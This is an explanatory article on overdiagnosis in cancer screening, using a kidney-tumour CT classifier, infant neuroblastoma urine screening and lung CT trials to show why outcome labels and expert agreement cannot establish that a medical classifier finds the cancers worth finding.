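# Overdiagnosis and late outcome labels: what cancer screening shows about classifiers that outperform their examiners

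## Overdiagnosis, outcome labels and the missing comparison

Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a condition that would never have caused symptoms or death in that person's lifetime. It is a side effect of screening (testing people who have no symptoms), and researchers have studied it most closely in cancer. Pathologists identify cancer by how cells look under a microscope, but some growths that look like cancer stay small, shrink, or grow so slowly that the person dies of something else first. Researchers discovered the problem by following large groups of screened and unscreened people for years and comparing them. Developers of medical AI now face it too, because they train and test classifiers (programs that sort cases into classes) on recorded diagnoses.

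On 4 December 2026 the journal *Nature Health* published a test of RADAR, a University of Cambridge program that looks for kidney tumours on CT scans. It works on low-dose scans made without the injected contrast dye that hospitals normally use to show these tumours. According to Faisal (2026) on the technology news site Paktechstan, the Cambridge team ran it on scans of 3,999 people from the Yorkshire Kidney Screening Trial, and it flagged all 13 cancers that pathologists had confirmed, all five benign kidney tumours, and four of eight lesions that needed further assessment. The four it missed measured 18 millimetres or less. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.983, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The trial's own readers had overlooked one of the masses it flagged, which measured 2.3 centimetres.

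A perfect score on only 13 cancers is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 75%. A bigger gap is that "confirmed" means only that a pathologist has established from a tissue sample that a growth is cancer. The sample does not settle whether the person would ever have suffered from it, or whether finding it early did any good. The trial's protocol, *The Yorkshire Kidney Screening Trial (YKST)* (Usher-Smith, Godoy and colleagues, 2022), lists as unresolved whether earlier detection of kidney cancer reduces deaths or leads to overdiagnosis, and the video for participants explained the same uncertainty. *Abdominal noncontrast computed tomography scanning to screen for kidney cancer* (Stewart, Godoy and colleagues, 2024) reports that 4,019 current and former smokers aged 55 to 80 had the scan, and that ten of them had a proven kidney cancer within six months. (RADAR's count of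 13 is presumably higher because more lesions had been biopsied or operated on by the time of the later study.) Six months is far too short to learn how any of these tumours would have developed.

There is reason to suspect that some kidney cancers are harmless. *The global burden of kidney cancer* links three decades of rising diagnoses to scans that pick up small, slow-growing masses by accident, as well as to rising obesity. *The mapping of cancer incidence and mortality trends in the UK* found that deaths from kidney cancer in Britain also rose between 1980 and 2013, but by much less than diagnoses did. *The Evolving Clinical Management of Genitourinary Cancers Amid the COVID-19 Pandemic* puts the rate at which small kidney masses spread at close to 1%, and describes how surgeons have moved from operating on every solid mass to watching small ones with repeat scans. We can't work out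 from these findings how many of the 13 were harmless.

### False positives, misdiagnosis and overtreatment

RADAR produced many false positives, which are alarms about a disease the person does not have. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged, was 93.4%. If that figure covers everyone in the test without a confirmed cancer, the program flagged about 260 people who had none, or about 20 for every cancer. Further tests can clear these people, but not an overdiagnosed person, who does have cancer cells. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, warn that researchers often confuse false positives with overdiagnosis, and they reserve "over-detection" for findings that turn out benign. A better detector can sharply reduce false positives while leaving overdiagnosis unchanged or increasing it.

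In its simple form, misdiagnosis means giving the patient's condition the wrong name. *My healthy future*, a report by the British health-policy body the PHG Foundation, gives the example of diagnosing heart failure when the patient has pneumonia. The foundation also counts it as misdiagnosis when a label is so broad that it covers conditions with different prognoses, as with prostate cancer. On that view, the label "cancer" is itself at fault. This is a useful way to think about a classifier, because it learns the distinctions in its labels and is not trained to make others.

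Overtreatment concerns what doctors do after the diagnosis. Brodersen (2017), in *How to conduct research on overdiagnosis*, distinguishes between treating an overdiagnosed condition and giving anyone a treatment that the best evidence shows to be useless. A patient can also be overdiagnosed and never treated, if the doctors only watch the tumour, but still has to live with the diagnosis and the repeat scans.

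*Screening and overdiagnosis* describes how the definition of overdiagnosis changed. Researchers first defined it by the characteristics of the disease, regardless of who had it. Under the later definition, a patient is overdiagnosed if the condition would not have caused symptoms during the rest of their life. Whether a case qualifies therefore depends on what else might kill the patient and on lead time, the time by which screening brings a diagnosis forward.

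If a scan finds a tumour *T* years before it would have caused symptoms, and the patient's yearly risk of dying from anything else is a constant *h*, the chance of overdiagnosis is the chance that the patient dies of something else first, which is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. For a tumour found 15 years early, this is 26% in someone with a 2% yearly risk and 60% in someone older or sicker with a 6% yearly risk. For a tumour found 5 years early, the figures are 10% and 27%. A scan alone, however well a program reads it, leaves out the patient's risk of dying from other causes. The Yorkshire participants, whom the organisers selected for a high risk of lung cancer, were therefore more likely than other people of their age to die before a slow kidney tumour caused symptoms. A single overdiagnosis rate for a whole screening programme hides this variation between patients, a criticism that Vickers and colleagues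 make of the published estimates for prostate screening.

### What a classifier learns from

Developers train most medical classifiers by supervised learning, using past cases that each have an input *x*, such as a scan, and a label *L*, the recorded right answer. The program computes a score from each scan using a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly changes these numbers slightly to reduce the error between the score and the label. With the usual measure of error and enough data, the best score the program can reach is P(*L* = 1 | *x*), the probability of a positive label given the scan. If the label records whether a biopsy found cancer, the ideal program estimates the probability that a biopsy would find cancer, not the probability that the patient would benefit from finding it.

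Screening is meant to identify the people who gain from having their cancer found, but hospital databases don't record that gain. Developers therefore use a proxy called an outcome label, which is a later recorded event treated as the right answer. The possible labels can be ordered roughly by when the event occurs.

1. **Expert reading.** In Yorkshire, radiologists had two weeks to sort each scan into one of five categories, from normal to possible urological cancer. Every scan can have such a label, and treatment has had no chance to affect it. It also carries all the experts' mistakes.

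2. **Biopsy or surgical specimen.** This takes weeks or months and corrects many of those mistakes, but it exists only for people whom somebody decided to test. In the Yorkshire trial 25 people had a solid mass or complex cyst in the kidney, and the ten proven cancers came from among them. A tumour that no reader noticed gets no biopsy, and so drops out of the count of cancers that a program ought to have found.

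3. **Diagnosis within some years.** The developer waits, perhaps five years, and counts everyone whose record acquires a cancer diagnosis. This recovers tumours that the first readers missed. It also depends on how often people have scans and blood tests in the meantime, and a harmless cancer counts for exactly as much as a lethal one.

4. **Late-stage cancer.** This is closer to real harm and much rarer. Here treatment begins to distort the record, because a surgeon who removes a dangerous tumour early may prevent the event that would have shown it to be dangerous.

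5. **Death from the cancer.** It is rarer again, can take a decade or more to appear, and reflects every treatment the patient had along the way. UniSR's *Kidney Cancer* (2026), an announcement from Vita-Salute San Raffaele University in Milan, describes a model that predicts this outcome before surgery. Its developers trained it on 2,536 patients treated at one hospital and checked it on 580 from another. A low predicted risk from such a model might mean a harmless tumour, or a dangerous one that surgery usually cures.

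6. **Death from any cause.** Nobody has to judge what killed the patient, and deaths from unnecessary operations count too. Deaths as such are not rare, but the ones that screening could prevent are a sliver of the total, and treatment for every other disease affects the total as well.

Screening's effect on the last label would be too small to detect in this group. Usher-Smith and colleagues report that half of British kidney-cancer patients die of the disease. At that rate, five of the ten people with proven cancers would die of it, so screening could save at most five lives. If the 4,019 participants have a 2% yearly risk of death from other causes, about 735 of them will die within ten years. Chance alone would move that number up or down by about 25, which would hide a reduction of five.

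Developers and regulators therefore have strong practical reasons to stay near the top of the list. Researchers evaluate tests in general the same way. Moynihan, Henry and Moons (2014) observe in *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* that studies usually measure how well a test separates disease from no disease, and seldom how well it detects disease at a stage that matters clinically.

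### Two outcomes, one record

Waiting longer for a better label would still not be enough, because the target is a comparison between two courses of events and each patient lives through only one. Statisticians write the two as potential outcomes. Y(found and treated) is what happens to a person if screening finds the tumour and doctors treat it, and Y(left alone) is what happens to the same person if nobody looks. The benefit of finding the tumour is the difference between these outcomes.

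Three invented patients show why the record cannot supply that difference. Each has a small kidney cancer that a screening scan could find.

| Patient | Y(left alone) | Y(found and treated) |
|---|---|---|
| A | No symptoms; dies of heart disease at 84 | Has an operation; dies of heart disease at 84 |
| B | Dies of kidney cancer at 71 | Has an operation; dies of heart disease at 84 |
| C | Dies of kidney cancer at 71 | Has an operation; dies of kidney cancer at 71 |

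Patient A was overdiagnosed, so the operation brought only risk and discomfort. Screening extended B's life by thirteen years. C's cancer was progressive, meaning that it would have caused symptoms or death, so C was not overdiagnosed. But C also gained nothing from screening, because the cancer had already spread. Avoiding overdiagnosis is therefore not enough to ensure that screening helps the patient. If screening finds all three cancers, the files of A and B are identical, including the cause and date of death, so a classifier trained on those files cannot learn to tell the two patients apart.

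Real patients are in the same position. The University of Cambridge's *Combining kidney and lung cancer screening helps identify tumours before symptoms develop* describes a participant with no symptoms whose scan showed a tumour about 2.5 centimetres across. She was 81 when the university published her story. A biopsy showed cancer, doctors destroyed the tumour with focused ultrasound, and she had the all-clear a year after the scan. She is glad that she took part. She may be like B and right to be grateful, or she may be like A, and no later test on her could show which. The Dartmouth researcher Black explains in Dartmouth Medicine's *hunting too hard* that patients with harmless cancers do well after treatment, and doctors mistakenly credit the treatment.

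Hofmann (2017), in *On the Social Construction of Overdiagnosis*, says the core of the problem is that a doctor cannot tell whether the person in the consulting room is overdiagnosed. A diagnosis can be identified as an overdiagnosis only if the patient goes untreated, never develops symptoms and dies of something else. The record then contains Y(left alone), but too late to help the patient. Such records are scarce and hard to interpret. Barchuk, Nordlund and colleagues, in *Evidence categories in systematic assessment of cancer overdiagnosis*, cite American data on patients who had no specific treatment: 86% of those with prostate cancer, 58% with breast cancer and 20% with lung cancer were alive five years later. But five years is too short to rule out later symptoms or death from the cancer, and people who go without treatment differ from those who accept it.

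If chance decides who is offered screening, the two groups will be alike on average in their tumours and in everything else that might kill them. The unscreened group therefore shows what would have happened to the screened group without screening, which no individual record can show. If screening saves lives, fewer people in the screened group will die. If it finds harmless cancers, that group will still have more diagnoses after the harmful cancers in the other group have had time to cause symptoms. This comparison can establish, for example, that a fifth of the cancers found were harmless, but not who had them.

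The Yorkshire kidney study had no such comparison. It was part of a randomised trial of lung screening, but every eligible person who came to the second lung scan could have the kidney scan. The team planned to follow participants for ten years and to seek permission to use data on lung-trial members it had not invited. This would help, although people who attend lung screening twice are probably healthier and more careful than people who do not.

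Where no trial exists, researchers rely on indirect evidence. The classic sign of overdiagnosis is a steep rise in diagnoses while deaths stay flat. Barchuk and colleagues cite the surge in thyroid cancer diagnoses in South Korea, which specialists agree came from ultrasound at routine check-ups. Autopsies also provide evidence by showing how many people die with a tumour that did not contribute to their death. Both kinds of evidence show that people carry undetected cancers without symptoms, but they don't give a firm rate of overdiagnosis. Trends in diagnoses and deaths are hard to interpret because risk factors and treatments change during the same years, and researchers have not agreed on how large a rise in diagnoses counts as substantial.

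### Lead time and length bias

Without a comparison group, people tend to judge screening by survival after diagnosis. In kidney cancer, five-year survival is 87% for patients diagnosed at stage I and 12% for those diagnosed at stage IV, according to Usher-Smith and colleagues. This gap would exist even if early detection saved none of these patients, though it may well save some.

Lead time is one reason five-year survival can rise without anyone living longer. If a man's tumour would cause symptoms at 70 and kill him at 73, he survives three years after being diagnosed by his symptoms. If a scan finds the tumour at 64 and treatment achieves nothing, he still dies at 73 but survives nine years after diagnosis. In a group of such men, scanning raises five-year survival from 0% to 100%. Overdiagnosis inflates the figure further. If 40 of 100 patients with progressive cancers survive five years,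 adding 100 people with harmless cancers who all survive raises the rate from 40% to 70%, while the number of deaths stays at 60.

The other reason is length bias, the tendency of screening to find slow-growing disease because it stays detectable for longer. Suppose two kinds of tumour each arise at a rate of 10 a year in a town. The fast kind is detectable for 1 year before it causes symptoms and the slow kind for 10 years. Without screening, doctors see 10 of each a year. But on the day of a first screen, the town contains about 100 slow tumours, which arose over the past 10 years, and only about 10 fast ones, which arose over the past year.

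Later screening rounds find a more even mix of slow and fast tumours than the first. If a perfect test is repeated every two years, each later round finds 20 new slow tumours and 10 fast ones. Another 10 fast tumours arise and cause symptoms between rounds. These are interval cancers, diagnosed after a screen that was read as normal. Tumours that would never cause symptoms accumulate more than any other kind, because they stay detectable until the person dies, and a first screen finds all those that have accumulated. The Yorkshire study was the first kidney screen for nearly everyone in it.

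The mixture also affects a classifier's score. A program that finds all 100 slow tumours at that first screen but none of the 10 fast ones detects 91% of the total. Another that finds all 10 fast tumours and 70 of the slow ones detects 73%. Developers who choose by the share of cancers found will pick the first program, even though it misses every fast tumour. Slow tumours still matter, because many are progressive and a slow course leaves time for treatment to work, but the score does not distinguish those from the harmless ones.

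### What "superhuman" would mean

A superhuman classifier here means one that is more accurate about the target than the experts who would otherwise check it. Agreement with those experts cannot establish that. Suppose the experts answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and a program does so 95% of the time, with independent errors. They would then give the same answer in 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.90 for both right, plus 0.05 × 0.10 for both wrong). A flawless program would agree with the experts 90% of the time, while a program that copied their answers, mistakes included, would have the highest agreement, at 100%.

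A sensible reply is that experts can often check an answer they could not have produced. The trial's readers overlooked the 2.3-centimetre mass, for example, but people could look again once RADAR had flagged it. Biopsies are a stronger check because they do not depend on a radiologist's reading of the scan. With enough biopsies, a study could show that a program is better than radiologists at finding cancer, and that may happen soon for kidney tumours.

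It would show superiority on the biopsy label. Second looks and biopsies can't settle which cancers are worth finding, because the experts have no answer of their own to compare. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, a review, explains that at the point of early diagnosis nobody can distinguish an overdiagnosed condition from one that would later cause symptoms, so doctors manage them all alike. Suppose a rival to RADAR flags ten of the 13 confirmed cancers but not the other three. It is worse by the published measure, with 77% detected against 100%. If the three tumours would never have caused symptoms, and the rival left them unflagged because it had detected some sign of that, it is the better program. If they were dangerous, it made three serious mistakes. Once doctors have treated those three patients successfully, their records look the same in either case.

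## Infant neuroblastoma screening: more diagnoses, no fewer deaths

Neuroblastoma is a cancer of immature nerve cells that mostly affects children under five. The UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for neuroblastoma* (2015) describes three courses it can take. Some tumours shrink or vanish without treatment (spontaneous regression), some mature into benign growths, and the rest spread quickly and threaten the child's life. Doctors grade the spread from stage 1, a tumour in one place that a surgeon can remove, to stage 4, cancer that has reached distant parts of the body. Among children diagnosed in their first year, 83% survive at least five years, compared with 43% of those diagnosed between the ages of one and four.

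That gap made early detection look promising, and a cheap test was available. Between 75% and 90% of neuroblastomas release into the urine breakdown products of catecholamines, the family of hormones that includes adrenaline. Parents pressed filter paper against a wet nappy and sent the paper to a laboratory, which measured two of these chemicals. Bananas and vanilla can also raise the readings, according to the US National Cancer Institute's evidence summary, *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)*.

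### How Japan came to screen every infant

Doctors in Kyoto began testing six-month-olds for neuroblastoma in 1973. Survival among the city's patients then rose from 17.1% to 72.2%. Katanoda (2016), in *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*, thinks this result must have encouraged paediatricians who had watched many children die. He adds that deaths per head of population would have been a better measure, but fewer than 100 Japanese children a year died of the disease, so data from one city might not have shown whether screening reduced deaths even after decades. The government extended screening nationwide in the mid-1980s without a controlled trial.

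The national figures looked even better at first. *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening*, part of Testing Treatments' guide to fair tests of medical care, reports that screening found more than 337 infants with neuroblastoma in the first three years, and that 97% of them were alive in 1990. The early Japanese researchers had counted survival from the date of diagnosis, so lead time automatically lengthened it. When an Australian specialist recalculated their results from each child's date of birth, the difference between screened and unscreened children disappeared. New South Wales then dropped its plans for a screening programme.

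Honjo, Doran and colleagues (2003), in *Neuroblastoma trends in Osaka, Japan, and Great Britain 1970-1994*, compared Osaka, where infants were screened, with Great Britain, where they were not. In Osaka, diagnoses among children under one rose from 25.9 per million in the 1970s to 240.2 in 1991–1994. Yearly deaths among all children there hardly changed, from 3.9 to 4.1 per million, while in Britain they fell from 5.7 to 5.0. Metastatic tumours (those that had spread to distant sites) did not become less common among Osaka's older children.

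The same data show how survival could improve so much without a fall in deaths. In the 1970s, the cumulative risk from birth to age 15 in Osaka was about 103 diagnoses and 52 deaths per million children. By the early 1990s, it was 350 diagnoses and about 57 deaths. Deaths therefore fell from about half the number of diagnoses to 16%, almost entirely because there were more diagnoses.

Osaka's laboratories also switched to a better urine test in 1988. The first test showed only roughly how much of one chemical the urine contained, while the new one measured exact amounts. Ioka, Inoue and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma at 6 Months*, followed children born before, during and after the programme.

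| Years of birth | Screening in Osaka | Diagnoses before age 1, per 100,000 births | Deaths before age 5, per 100,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1979 | None | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 1985–1987 | First test | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| 1988–2003 | More accurate test | 17.6 | 3.7 |
| 2004–2005 | None | 3.9 | 1.3 |

The number of infants diagnosed more than doubled after the more accurate test came into use, partly because participation rose from about 60% to between 68% and 81%. Deaths fell in those years, but they stayed low after screening stopped (though the last figure is based on only two deaths). Survival also improved greatly among children aged two and over, most of whom doctors would have diagnosed from symptoms. Better treatment explains this pattern more easily than screening does.

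### The Quebec and German studies

Quebec was unusually well placed to study neuroblastoma screening because it already collected urine from three-week-old babies to look for inherited disorders. Between 1989 and 1994 it offered tests at three weeks and six months to 476,654 children, and 92% took part. The researchers compared them with unscreened children in Ontario, the rest of Canada and parts of the United States. They decided against a randomised trial because the province was advertising the test to all parents, which would have made the groups hard to keep separate. *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* (Woods, 2021), an editorial by the lead author of the study's main reports, gives a total of 118 diagnoses, compared with the 54.5 the researchers had expected. Advanced disease in older children, which screening should have made rarer, was if anything more common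 than expected.

Deaths did not fall either. The standardised mortality ratio, which divides the number of deaths by the number expected at the comparison population's rates, was 1.39 against the rest of Canada (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 2.30). The interval runs from 15% fewer deaths than expected to more than twice as many, and is this wide because only about 23 screened children died of the disease.

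German researchers tested children at about one year old, hoping that many of the harmless tumours would have gone by then. In *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age*, Schilling, Spix and colleagues (2002) offered the test to 2,581,188 children in six of the 16 German states and used 2,117,600 children in the other states as controls. About 61% of the families accepted. Stage 4 disease affected 3.7 per 100,000 screened children and 3.8 per 100,000 controls, and the death rates were 1.3 and 1.2 per 100,000. The researchers estimated that screening had overdiagnosed 7 children per 100,000, with a range of 4.6 to 9.2. Since the test found about 10 cancers per 100,000 children screened, roughly two in three of the children diagnosed had a tumour that would never have caused them problems.

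Spix, Michaelis and colleagues (2003) separated overdiagnosis from early diagnosis in *Lead-time and overdiagnosis estimation in neuroblastoma screening*. If screening only brings diagnoses forward, a surplus of cases at the age of screening will be followed by an equal shortage at later ages, because doctors have already found those tumours. The surplus at age one was much larger than the later shortage. About 1 case per 100,000 was diagnosed earlier, by 15 months on average, and the other 6.8 per 100,000 did not correspond to any cases among the older controls.

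*Neuroblastoma Screening at 1 Year of Age* (Berthold, Spix and colleagues, 2021) followed up the German children 20 years after the programme ended and found that the surplus of diagnoses remained. Doctors had diagnosed neuroblastoma between the ages of one and six in 13.4 per 100,000 children in the screening states, including those whose families had declined screening, and in 9.3 per 100,000 in the control states. All of the increase was in stages 1 to 3. Deaths within ten years of diagnosis were 3.5 per 100,000 births in the screening states and 3.8 in the control states, a difference well within chance.

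Neither study assigned individual children to screening at random, and the Japanese health economist Hisashige (2014), in *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan*, criticizes both designs. Quebec began with a less accurate test than Japan's later one. In Germany the screened states were mainly in the former West and the control states mainly in the former East, where doctors might have recorded or treated the disease differently. Berthold and colleagues partly answer this, because they also compared the screened children with those born before and after the study years and found no difference in deaths. The small number of deaths is a harder objection to answer. The final German rates amount to 80 to 90 deaths in each group, and chance could hide a reduction of about 30%.

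### The Japanese evidence in favour

Hisashige's own study is the best evidence that screening worked. He compared 3.71 million Japanese children who had the more accurate test with 0.60 million in the same areas who did not. By age six, neuroblastoma had killed about 15 per million of the screened children and 33 per million of the others. The screened children also had 60% fewer advanced tumours between ages one and four.

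The weakness is that families chose which group to be in. Hisashige considers this a minor problem, since nobody knows of risk factors for neuroblastoma that could differ between the groups. But parents who skip a free test may be slower to take a sick child to hospital. A government-funded team that found a similar advantage (72% lower mortality) planned to check whether the unscreened children also died more often of unrelated causes. The urine test could hardly explain such a difference. According to Katanoda, the health ministry did not let the team use death certificates for this, so the check never happened.

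Japan's government stopped the programme in 2003, after the Quebec and German results came out, which provided another test of screening. If screening had halved the death rate among the 86% of children who took part in Hisashige's areas, ending it should have raised deaths there by about 80%. The National Cancer Institute describes a study of national figures from 1993 to 2014 in which mortality hardly changed in any age group. Improving treatment might have masked a small rise, but probably not one that large. In Osaka, diagnoses among infants fell from 139 per million in 2000–2004 to 27.5 in 2005–2009, almost exactly the rate of the late 1970s. Overall deaths stayed at 2.7 per million children a year.

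### Which tumours the test found

In the main German study, the test found cancer in 149 children, three of whom had died by the 2002 report. Another 55 children tested negative but later developed neuroblastoma, and 14 of them died. Children whose cancer the test missed were about 13 times as likely to die as those whose cancer it found.

A smaller German pilot gives more detail about the missed tumours. *Which Cases Are Found and Missed by Neuroblastoma Screening at 1 Year?*, by Berthold, Baillot and colleagues, reports that the test found nine cancers, only one of them at stage 4. Ten more children fell ill 8 to 35 months after a negative result, seven of them with stage 4 disease. Five of nine missed tumours carried extra copies of MYCN, a gene linked to aggressive growth. Three of the ten released none of the chemicals the test measures, even at diagnosis, so measuring those chemicals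 better would not have caught them at that point.

Woods gives two further reasons why screening failed to prevent deaths. Some dangerous tumours grow so fast that they are undetectable at the screening age but advanced soon afterwards, an extreme form of length bias. Others resist treatment even when small, so finding them earlier does not help. Most of the tumours the test did find would have regressed or been cured by surgery and mild chemotherapy anyway.

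Testing children at a later age did not solve the problem. After the national programme ended, part of Osaka prefecture tested children at 18 months. *Results of mass screening for neuroblastoma in 18-month-old infants in Osaka area* reports 14 neuroblastomas among 142,423 children, 12 of them very low risk and two high risk.

### Watching tumours without treating them

The population figures imply that many tumours would have disappeared unnoticed, and some Japanese doctors saw this begin to happen. Yamamoto (1998), in *SPONTANEOUS REGRESSION OF LOCALIZED NEUROBLASTOMA DETECTED BY MASS-SCREENING*, describes 25 infants in Saitama whose cancers were found by screening at six months. With the parents' consent, doctors left 12 untreated and examined them about once a month by ultrasound and urine test. Eleven had tumours under 5 centimetres that had not spread far or grown into the spinal canal,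 and one had stage 3 disease. Over 4 to 27 months, 11 of the 12 tumours shrank, including one that first grew until the child was a year old, and the other grew slightly. None had vanished by the last examination.

*Observation of untreated patients with neuroblastoma detected by mass screening* (Yoneda, 2001) reports a similar programme in which five of eight tumours regressed. Surgeons removed the other three after 6 to 10 months, and all eight children survived without the cancer returning. In a later study of infants with localised tumours, Hero, Simon and Spitz saw complete regression in 17 children within 20 months of diagnosis. Three-year survival was 99% among infants whose tumours surgeons left in place, no different from survival among those who had surgery or chemotherapy.

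Following these children came close to providing the outcome that medical records usually lack, and a few months of scans were often enough to see it. But the doctors had chosen infants whose tumours looked safe, so the proportion that regressed can't be applied to every tumour found by screening.

The amount of overdiagnosis in infant neuroblastoma is also a poor guide to the amount in most other cancers, such as kidney cancer. Neuroblastoma is one of the few cancers that sometimes disappear without treatment, and *Regressive Neuroblastoma*, a 2026 paper, puts the proportion at about half for localised tumours in infants. A one-year-old, unlike an older adult, has almost no chance of dying from something else first, so nearly all of the German overdiagnosis must come from tumours that stopped growing, matured or shrank.

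### What a model would have learned

The urine test was a simple chemical measurement. If a developer had instead trained a program on the German samples, using a pathologist's confirmation of neuroblastoma as the outcome label, the label would have been accurate, since the overdiagnosed children did have neuroblastoma. Measured against that label, the urine test performed respectably, finding 149 of the 204 cancers (73%) that doctors eventually diagnosed among the screened children. But it identified three of the 17 children who died.

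About as many children per 100,000 died in the unscreened control group as in the screened group, so early treatment probably doesn't explain why all but three of the 149 children survived.

Training on this label in the first years would have made matters worse, because the developer would have counted the 55 missed children as healthy until they fell ill and were diagnosed. The program would have learned to classify urine from a child with a fast-growing tumour as normal, and that answer would have been scored as correct on the developer's test data. Waiting a few years would have corrected those 55 labels, but the roughly 100 children with harmless tumours would still have counted as correct detections and made up about half of all the positive cases.

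A developer could try to add the missing distinction by labelling tumours as regressing or progressing. Doctors could not have provided those labels from a scan or a chart, because Hero and colleagues found that the known clinical risk factors did not separate the two kinds. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers looked for biological markers that could reliably separate them and found no prospective study that had tested one. The two Japanese observation programmes recorded what happened to untreated tumours, but they included only 20 infants in total.

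## Lung screening by CT: one trial, two estimates of harmless cancers

Low-dose CT scans of the lungs, unlike the infant urine test, save lives. The US National Lung Screening Trial enrolled 53,452 current and former heavy smokers aged 55 to 74 between 2002 and 2004. It randomly assigned half to three yearly CT scans and half to three yearly chest X-rays. In 2011 the researchers reported 20% fewer lung cancer deaths in the CT group. The CT scans also found more cancers than the X-rays did. The researchers estimated in 2014 that 18.5% of the cancers found by CT were harmless, but in 2019 they lowered the estimate to 3.1%. Both estimates used the same participants, scans and formula, but the second had about five more years of follow-up.

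### Counting the extra cancers

Researchers call the formula the excess-incidence estimator. Excess incidence is how many more diagnoses a screened group has than a comparable unscreened group after enough follow-up. The calculation has four steps.

1. Offer screening to one randomly chosen group for a few years, then stop.
2. Keep counting cancers in both groups, whether a scan or symptoms led to the diagnosis.
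3. Subtract the control group's count from the screened group's, adjusting for any difference in group size.
4. Divide the surplus by the number of cancers that the screening scans found.

*Overdiagnosis in low-dose computed tomography screening for lung cancer* (Patz, Pinsky and colleagues, 2014) estimates an 18.5% chance that a lung cancer found by CT screening is overdiagnosed (95% confidence interval 5.4% to 30.6%). After 6.4 years, the CT group had 1,089 lung cancers and the X-ray group had 969, a difference of 120. The screening scans had found 649 of the 1,089, and the others were found between scans or after the last one. The estimate is 120 divided by 649.

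Because of lead time, the surplus can include progressive cancers as well as harmless ones. A progressive cancer that a scan finds early counts towards the surplus until a similar cancer in the control group causes symptoms.

Let *p* be the share of screen-detected cancers that are harmless, and let S(*t*) be the share of the remaining cancers that would still be undiagnosed *t* years later if nobody had been screened. The estimator gives *p* + (1 − *p*) × S(*t*), which is close to *p* only when S(*t*) is close to zero. *Overdiagnosis of lung cancer with low-dose CT screening* (Brodersen, Voss and colleagues, 2020) uses an average lead time of 3.6 years. If lead times follow an exponential distribution with that average, and 10% of the cancers found at a single screen are harmless, the estimate changes with *t* as follows.

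| Years after the screen | Estimated overdiagnosis | True overdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 62% | 10% |
| 5 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 16% | 10% |
| 15 | 11% | 10% |

The fall in the middle column is called catch-up, because the control group's diagnoses are catching up with the screened group's. People in the control group who die of something else before their cancer is diagnosed are never counted, which is correct, because finding their cancers would have been overdiagnosis. *Quantifying Overdiagnosis for Multicancer Detection Tests*, a methods paper, describes the estimator's bias as negligible if follow-up is long enough, but its confidence intervals as wide.

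### How 18.5% became 3.1%

The later estimate comes from *Lung Cancer Incidence and Mortality with Extended Follow-up* (National Lung Screening Trial Research Team, 2019), which traced participants through state cancer registries for a median of 11.3 years. By then the CT group had 1,701 lung cancers and the X-ray group had 1,681. The surplus had shrunk to 20, which gives an estimate of 20 / 649, or 3.1%.

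Between the two analyses, doctors diagnosed 612 more cancers in the CT group and 712 more in the X-ray group. The additional 100 in the X-ray group closed most of the gap between the groups, so most of the surplus that had looked like overdiagnosis in 2014 was early diagnosis.

The 3.1% estimate is much less certain than it looks. If the number of cancers in each group follows a Poisson distribution, the surplus of 20 has a 95% interval of about −94 to 134, or −14% to 21% of the screen-detected cancers. The later counts alone therefore don't rule out 18.5%. The better argument for a low figure is that the surplus shrank over time in the same people, as expected if much of it was due to lead time.

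Nearly all of the change came from the faster-growing kinds of cancer. Bronchioloalveolar carcinoma is a slow-growing type that doctors rarely find without CT. Pathologists stopped using the name after 2011 and divided these tumours among several new categories. The CT group had 121 bronchioloalveolar carcinomas, 75 more than the X-ray group's 46. Screening had found 95, so the estimated overdiagnosis for this type was 79%, the same as in 2014. For all other types together, the CT group went from 45 more cancers than the X-ray group to 55 fewer.

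So the overall surplus of 20 is 75 extra slow cancers minus a shortage of 55 cancers of other types. That shortage could be due to chance. If the true difference in the other types is zero, overdiagnosis is 75 / 649, or about 12%, close to the 11% that Patz's team had obtained from a mathematical model of lead time. But 12% could also be too high, because some bronchioloalveolar carcinomas, if left alone, might have grown into tumours that a pathologist would have classified as another type. The X-ray group's later cancers may therefore include counterparts of these carcinomas. The team's model also predicted that about a quarter of the screen-detected slow cancers would cause symptoms within ten years.

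### Denmark, Italy and the comparison group

Smaller European trials compared CT with no screening and got very different answers.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Lung cancers, CT v control | Follow-up after last screen | Estimated overdiagnosis (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, first analysis | 53,452 | Chest X-ray | 1,089 v 969 | 4.5 years | 18.5% (5.4 to 30.6) |
| US, extended | 53,452 | Chest X-ray | 1,701 v 1,681 | 9.3 years | 3.1% (about −14 to 21) |
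| Danish | 4,104 | No screening | 96 v 53 | 5 years | 67.2% (38 to 96) |
| Italian | 3,206 | No screening | 67 v 71 | About 5 years | −13% (−78 to 52) |

The Italian scans found early cancers. *The 50-Year Journey of Lung Cancer Screening*, a review, reports 24 stage I cancers in the CT group and eight in the control group, but the total number of cancers was almost the same in both. A negative rate of overdiagnosis makes no sense unless scanning prevents cancer, so the −13% is best read as zero with a lot of noise.

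Small numbers explain part of the gap between the Danish and Italian estimates, whose intervals overlap between 38% and 52%. But when Brodersen and colleagues compared five European trials, including these two, the estimates differed by more than chance would usually produce. Length of follow-up can't explain the gap, because it was about the same in both countries. About 20% of the Danish controls had at least one scan, but that would have lowered the Danish estimate. The populations may have differed, or Danish radiologists and pathologists may have had a lower threshold for calling something cancer.

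The American comparison group received chest X-rays, which can overdiagnose too. *Targeting lung cancer screening to individuals at greatest risk* cites an older trial of X-rays and sputum tests in which about 51% of the cancers found were probably overdiagnosed, judging by 16 years of follow-up. Harmless cancers found by X-ray add to the control group's count and cancel out some of those found by CT. If CT found 80 harmless cancers and X-rays found 30, the surplus would be only 50. The US figures therefore measure how much more CT overdiagnoses than X-rays do. A person choosing between a CT scan and no scan needs to know how much CT overdiagnoses compared with no screening.

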